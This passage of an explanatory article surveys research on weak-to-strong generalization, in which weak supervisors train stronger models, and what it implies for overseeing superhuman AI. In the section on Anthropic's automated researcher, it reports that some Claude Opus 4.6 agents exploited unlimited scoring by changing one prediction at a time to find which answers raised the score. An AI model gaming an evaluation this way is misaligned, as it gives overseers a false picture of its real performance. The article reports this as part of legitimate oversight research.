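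The confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It slightly reduced accuracy when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. Like sharpening, it should help only if the student's early predictions are mostly right.

### How many errors the students copied

A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. In the example with a 60% supervisor and a 72% student, suppose that out of 100 questions the student agrees with 54 of the supervisor's 60 correct answers, copies 22 of its 40 errors, and answers the other 18 correctly. The student is then right on 54 + 18 = 72 questions but agrees with the supervisor on 54 + 22 = 76. Burns and colleagues often found that agreement under plain training was noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy,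 so the students were copying some of the errors.

But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The confidence loss reduced the copying further. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had learned from.

Longer training tended to increase the copying. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell. In reward modelling, the fall began well before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a real weak supervisor doesn't have. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect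 imitation and no gain. The student's advantage under plain training therefore depends on not fitting those labels completely.

These results are three years old, and the models are several generations behind current ones. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to explain when the effect occurs and to find methods that recover more of the gap.

### Random errors and systematic ones

As in the chess examples, errors can cancel out only if they are scattered rather than consistent. If a supervisor gets 40% of its yes-or-no labels wrong at random, the correct label is still more common for every kind of question. If it instead mislabels every question that contains a negation, a student can learn the mistake as a simple rule.

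Burns and colleagues tested this contrast with simple classifiers built on a language model's internal activity. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's, and the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

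They also made copying trivial in the language tasks by adding the supervisor's answer to each question. Students with plain training then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% without the added answer. With the confidence loss, the figure fell from around 80% to about 5%. A student can therefore lose its ability to outperform a weak supervisor when the supervisor's answers become easy to predict.

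Omissions can also pass from supervisor to student. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of linear regression, if the supervisor can't represent something relevant to the answer, the student learns to ignore it too, even if the student could have learned it from correct labels.

### What the student already knows

A strong base model may already have most of the knowledge that a task needs, so the weak labels may mainly specify which task to do. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

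They also trained linear classifiers to read the correct answers from a student's internal activity. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original base model and 78% after the model had learned from weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier to read. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a theory on the same idea, assuming that the strong model learned the relevant features in pretraining.

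*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a 70% supervisor and end up at 75% because the two have complementary knowledge. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student on 60. If both are right on 40, at least one is right on 90, so the student has a lot to gain by combining what they know. If the student's 60 correct answers are all among the supervisor's 70, combining their knowledge adds nothing to the supervisor's. The paper found that such differences help explain the gains across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks.

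The same paper found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for using one model to supervise another, because a supervisor can't correct mistakes it shares with its student. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so researchers comparing models in this way have to measure shared mistakes rather than total agreement.

### Early stopping and limited data

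*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows step by step how a student can correct its supervisor's labels during training. Its mathematical model resembles recognizing dogs in pictures that show a face, a tail or both. The weak supervisor can learn faces but not tails, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. When a picture shows both, the supervisor gives the right label because of the face, and the stronger student learns from these pictures that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then recognize a dog from its tail alone, even though the supervisor's labels for such pictures were guesses.

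Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error on new pictures while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. When they continued training until the student fitted every label, its error rose to about the supervisor's level. This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in language models.

A student can outperform its teacher even without greater capacity or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which both models have the same form and train until they fit their data exactly. The student learns only from the teacher's predictions on new inputs, and it does better than the teacher when the number of these inputs falls within a certain range. Below that range it learns too little about the target, and above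 it the student can reproduce the teacher completely, including the noise the teacher picked up from its own training data.

Linear regression is far simpler than a language model, but Zeinalpour and Najafi note that *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports the same pattern in trained language models. Adding more examples labelled by a weaker teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable, so collecting more weak labels doesn't always help.

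### What disagreement with the supervisor can tell us

Several theoretical papers link a student's gain to its misfit, a measure of how much the trained student still disagrees with its supervisor. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give the general form of the result as

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{supervisor}} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon),$$

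where $\epsilon$ is a correction that vanishes in ideal cases.

The result resembles Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the supervisor's error has two perpendicular parts, one of size 3 that the student can represent and one of size 4 that it can't. The supervisor's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student that fits the supervisor best reproduces only the first part, so its squared error is 3² = 9 and its squared disagreement with the supervisor is 4² = 16. The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the squared disagreement, since 25 − 16 = 9.

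Charikar and colleagues proved the original version for squared error in 2024, under strong assumptions. The student must be the best possible fit to the supervisor and must be able to represent the correct answers. The set of possible students must also be convex, meaning that any blend of two students in the set is also in the set. Neural networks that output probabilities generally don't meet the last condition.

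Xu and colleagues drop the requirements that the set be convex and that it include the correct answers, but their result holds only on average over random variation in the data and training. Their correction $\epsilon$ vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student, so a student does best when it averages out the random effects of one supervisor's training. Their analysis also suggests that more confident students gain more, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

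The result doesn't mean that disagreement is good in itself. A student that answered at random would often disagree with its supervisor, but $\epsilon$ would also be large. Anyone can measure the misfit without correct labels, but calculating $\epsilon$ generally requires them.

### Choosing supervisors and labels

The same geometry implies that a more accurate supervisor can produce a less accurate student. The supervisor in the last example has a squared error of 25, of which its student inherits 9. Another supervisor might have an error with a part of size 4 that the student can represent and a part of size 1 that it can't. Its squared error is only 17, but its student inherits 16 of that.

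Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students that learn linearly from their labels. They also show that unlabelled data can't always settle which supervisor to use. In one example, two situations look identical without correct labels, but the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in the first and 1 higher in the second. A limited number of correct labels is enough to choose well. Developers may therefore benefit from paying experts to label a few questions very carefully, even if the experts can't label the whole training set.

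Another approach is to use weak labels only where the student needs them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the language model Qwen-14B to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. When asked which disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, with "cancer" as the proposed answer, it gave a 99.6% probability that it knew the answer. It gave 12.7% when asked to name the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles, with the wrong answer "respiratory sacs". The student learned from its own answer when this probability was high. Otherwise it learned from the weak label, which the researchers had first adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

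The table shows accuracy with GPT-2 as the supervisor on a set of science questions (SciQ) and two reading tests (BoolQ and CosmosQA).

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, plain training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

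Selective labelling did best on all three, but it recovered only 15% of the gap on BoolQ. The confidence loss left the BoolQ student less accurate than its supervisor, so the large gains of 2023 don't carry over to every model and task. Selective labelling also relies on correct labels, because the model learned to judge its own knowledge from other datasets with known answers.

*Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each weak label is correct. It removes the doubtful labels and trains a student on the rest. That student can then supervise the next one.

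Some recent methods avoid imitating the weak model's answers altogether. *Allspark* (2026) describes one in which a small model first improves through reinforcement learning, and the large student then gets a reward based on how that training changed the small model's probabilities:

$$r(y) = \log p_{\text{after}}(y) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y).$$

If the small model assigns a bad answer the same probability before and after its reinforcement learning, the student gets no reward for that answer. The small model's earlier tendencies should therefore mostly cancel out, whereas ordinary distillation would reward the student for copying them. The student would still learn errors that the small model acquired during the reinforcement learning.

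### Labels from a model's own consistency

If a base model already knows the answers, a supervisor may not be necessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label a whole dataset by themselves. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels $y_i$ for the examples $x_i$ that maximize

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

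The first part is a form of plausibility under the base model. It is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept. If most labels in a set mark true claims as true, then a "true" label on "a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers" is unlikely under the model. The second part prevents trivial solutions, such as giving every claim the same label, because two different answers to one question can't both be right.

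A model trained on its own coherent labels did about as well as one trained on correct labels, both at classifying TruthfulQA answers as correct or incorrect and at checking solutions to school mathematics problems. At judging which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, it clearly beat a model trained on crowdworkers' labels. Plausibility matched quality even on questions about common misconceptions, because the labeling method scores how well labels fit together rather than how often people repeat a claim.

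In another experiment, Llama models judged which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60% of the pairs right, while the models reached 80% with either their own coherent labels or correct ones. The models did much worse when prompted with the human labels. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, so the base model could have learned the pattern from text even though people are poor at judging it.

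The researchers also used the method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, without human preference labels. On average, its scores from a separate reward model matched those of a version trained on human labels. It scored higher in conversation and safety and lower in mathematics and coding.

Consistency can't identify a concept that nothing in the model favours. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. That failure is harmless, but the method could also settle on a coherent concept other than the intended one. For example, labelling every claim by what most people believe might be just as coherent as labelling it by whether it is true.

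In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this danger on several methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy questions. No method was reliable across the tests. On mathematics problems, the methods did worst when the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions. When asked to sort political statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. When normative political claims were mixed in with mathematics, one method classified all the typically liberal answers as correct.

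Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the confidence loss, so those may be more robust. But in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they warn that such failures may go unnoticed. These methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, so nobody can check whether a method has found the truth.

### Claude looks for a better method

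In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate this research. The supervisor had half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

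One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, in effect combines the weak supervisor's labels with the student's own consistency. Without using labels, it looks for a direction in the student's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. It gives little weight to training examples on which this direction and the supervisor disagree. It then adjusts the student until it prefers the same answer regardless of the order in which the two appear.

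The agents found these methods with the help of correct labels, though. They couldn't see the labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by changing one prediction at a time to see which answer raised the score. A developer with a superhuman student would have no such score to guide the search, so a finished method would help only if it also worked outside the setting where it was found.

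The evidence is mixed. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding when the researchers changed only its settings, but another method failed on coding. When they tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved results by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of getting the larger model's judgments was too crude.

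### Are weak models a fair stand-in for people?

Pretraining teaches a large model a great deal about what people say, but doesn't train it to predict how a particular small model will answer. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their students may have found it unusually hard to copy their supervisors. A superhuman model could predict a human supervisor's mistakes much more easily, and many human errors, such as popular misconceptions, are systematic. The experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the question shows how bad the result could be when errors are easy to copy.

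People's errors may also be concentrated on hard questions. One remedy is to train only on easy questions that people label reliably and hope that the ability carries over to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, accuracy improved overall, but on puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2000, the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

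Another objection is that the students' pretraining text already contained the answers. The language tasks cover subjects that people discuss at length online, such as basic science, so the weak supervisor's labels only had to bring out what better-informed people had written. Knowledge that no person has would not be in the text in that form, and might be much harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues addressed part of this objection with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were classifiers built on DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels, so they could not have seen the answers in pretraining. The larger student reached 64.2%, recovering about 41% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling of 74.9%. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out knowledge that nobody had stated explicitly for the student.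 But people had defined the categories and could recognize them, so the result does not show that a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge that nobody has.
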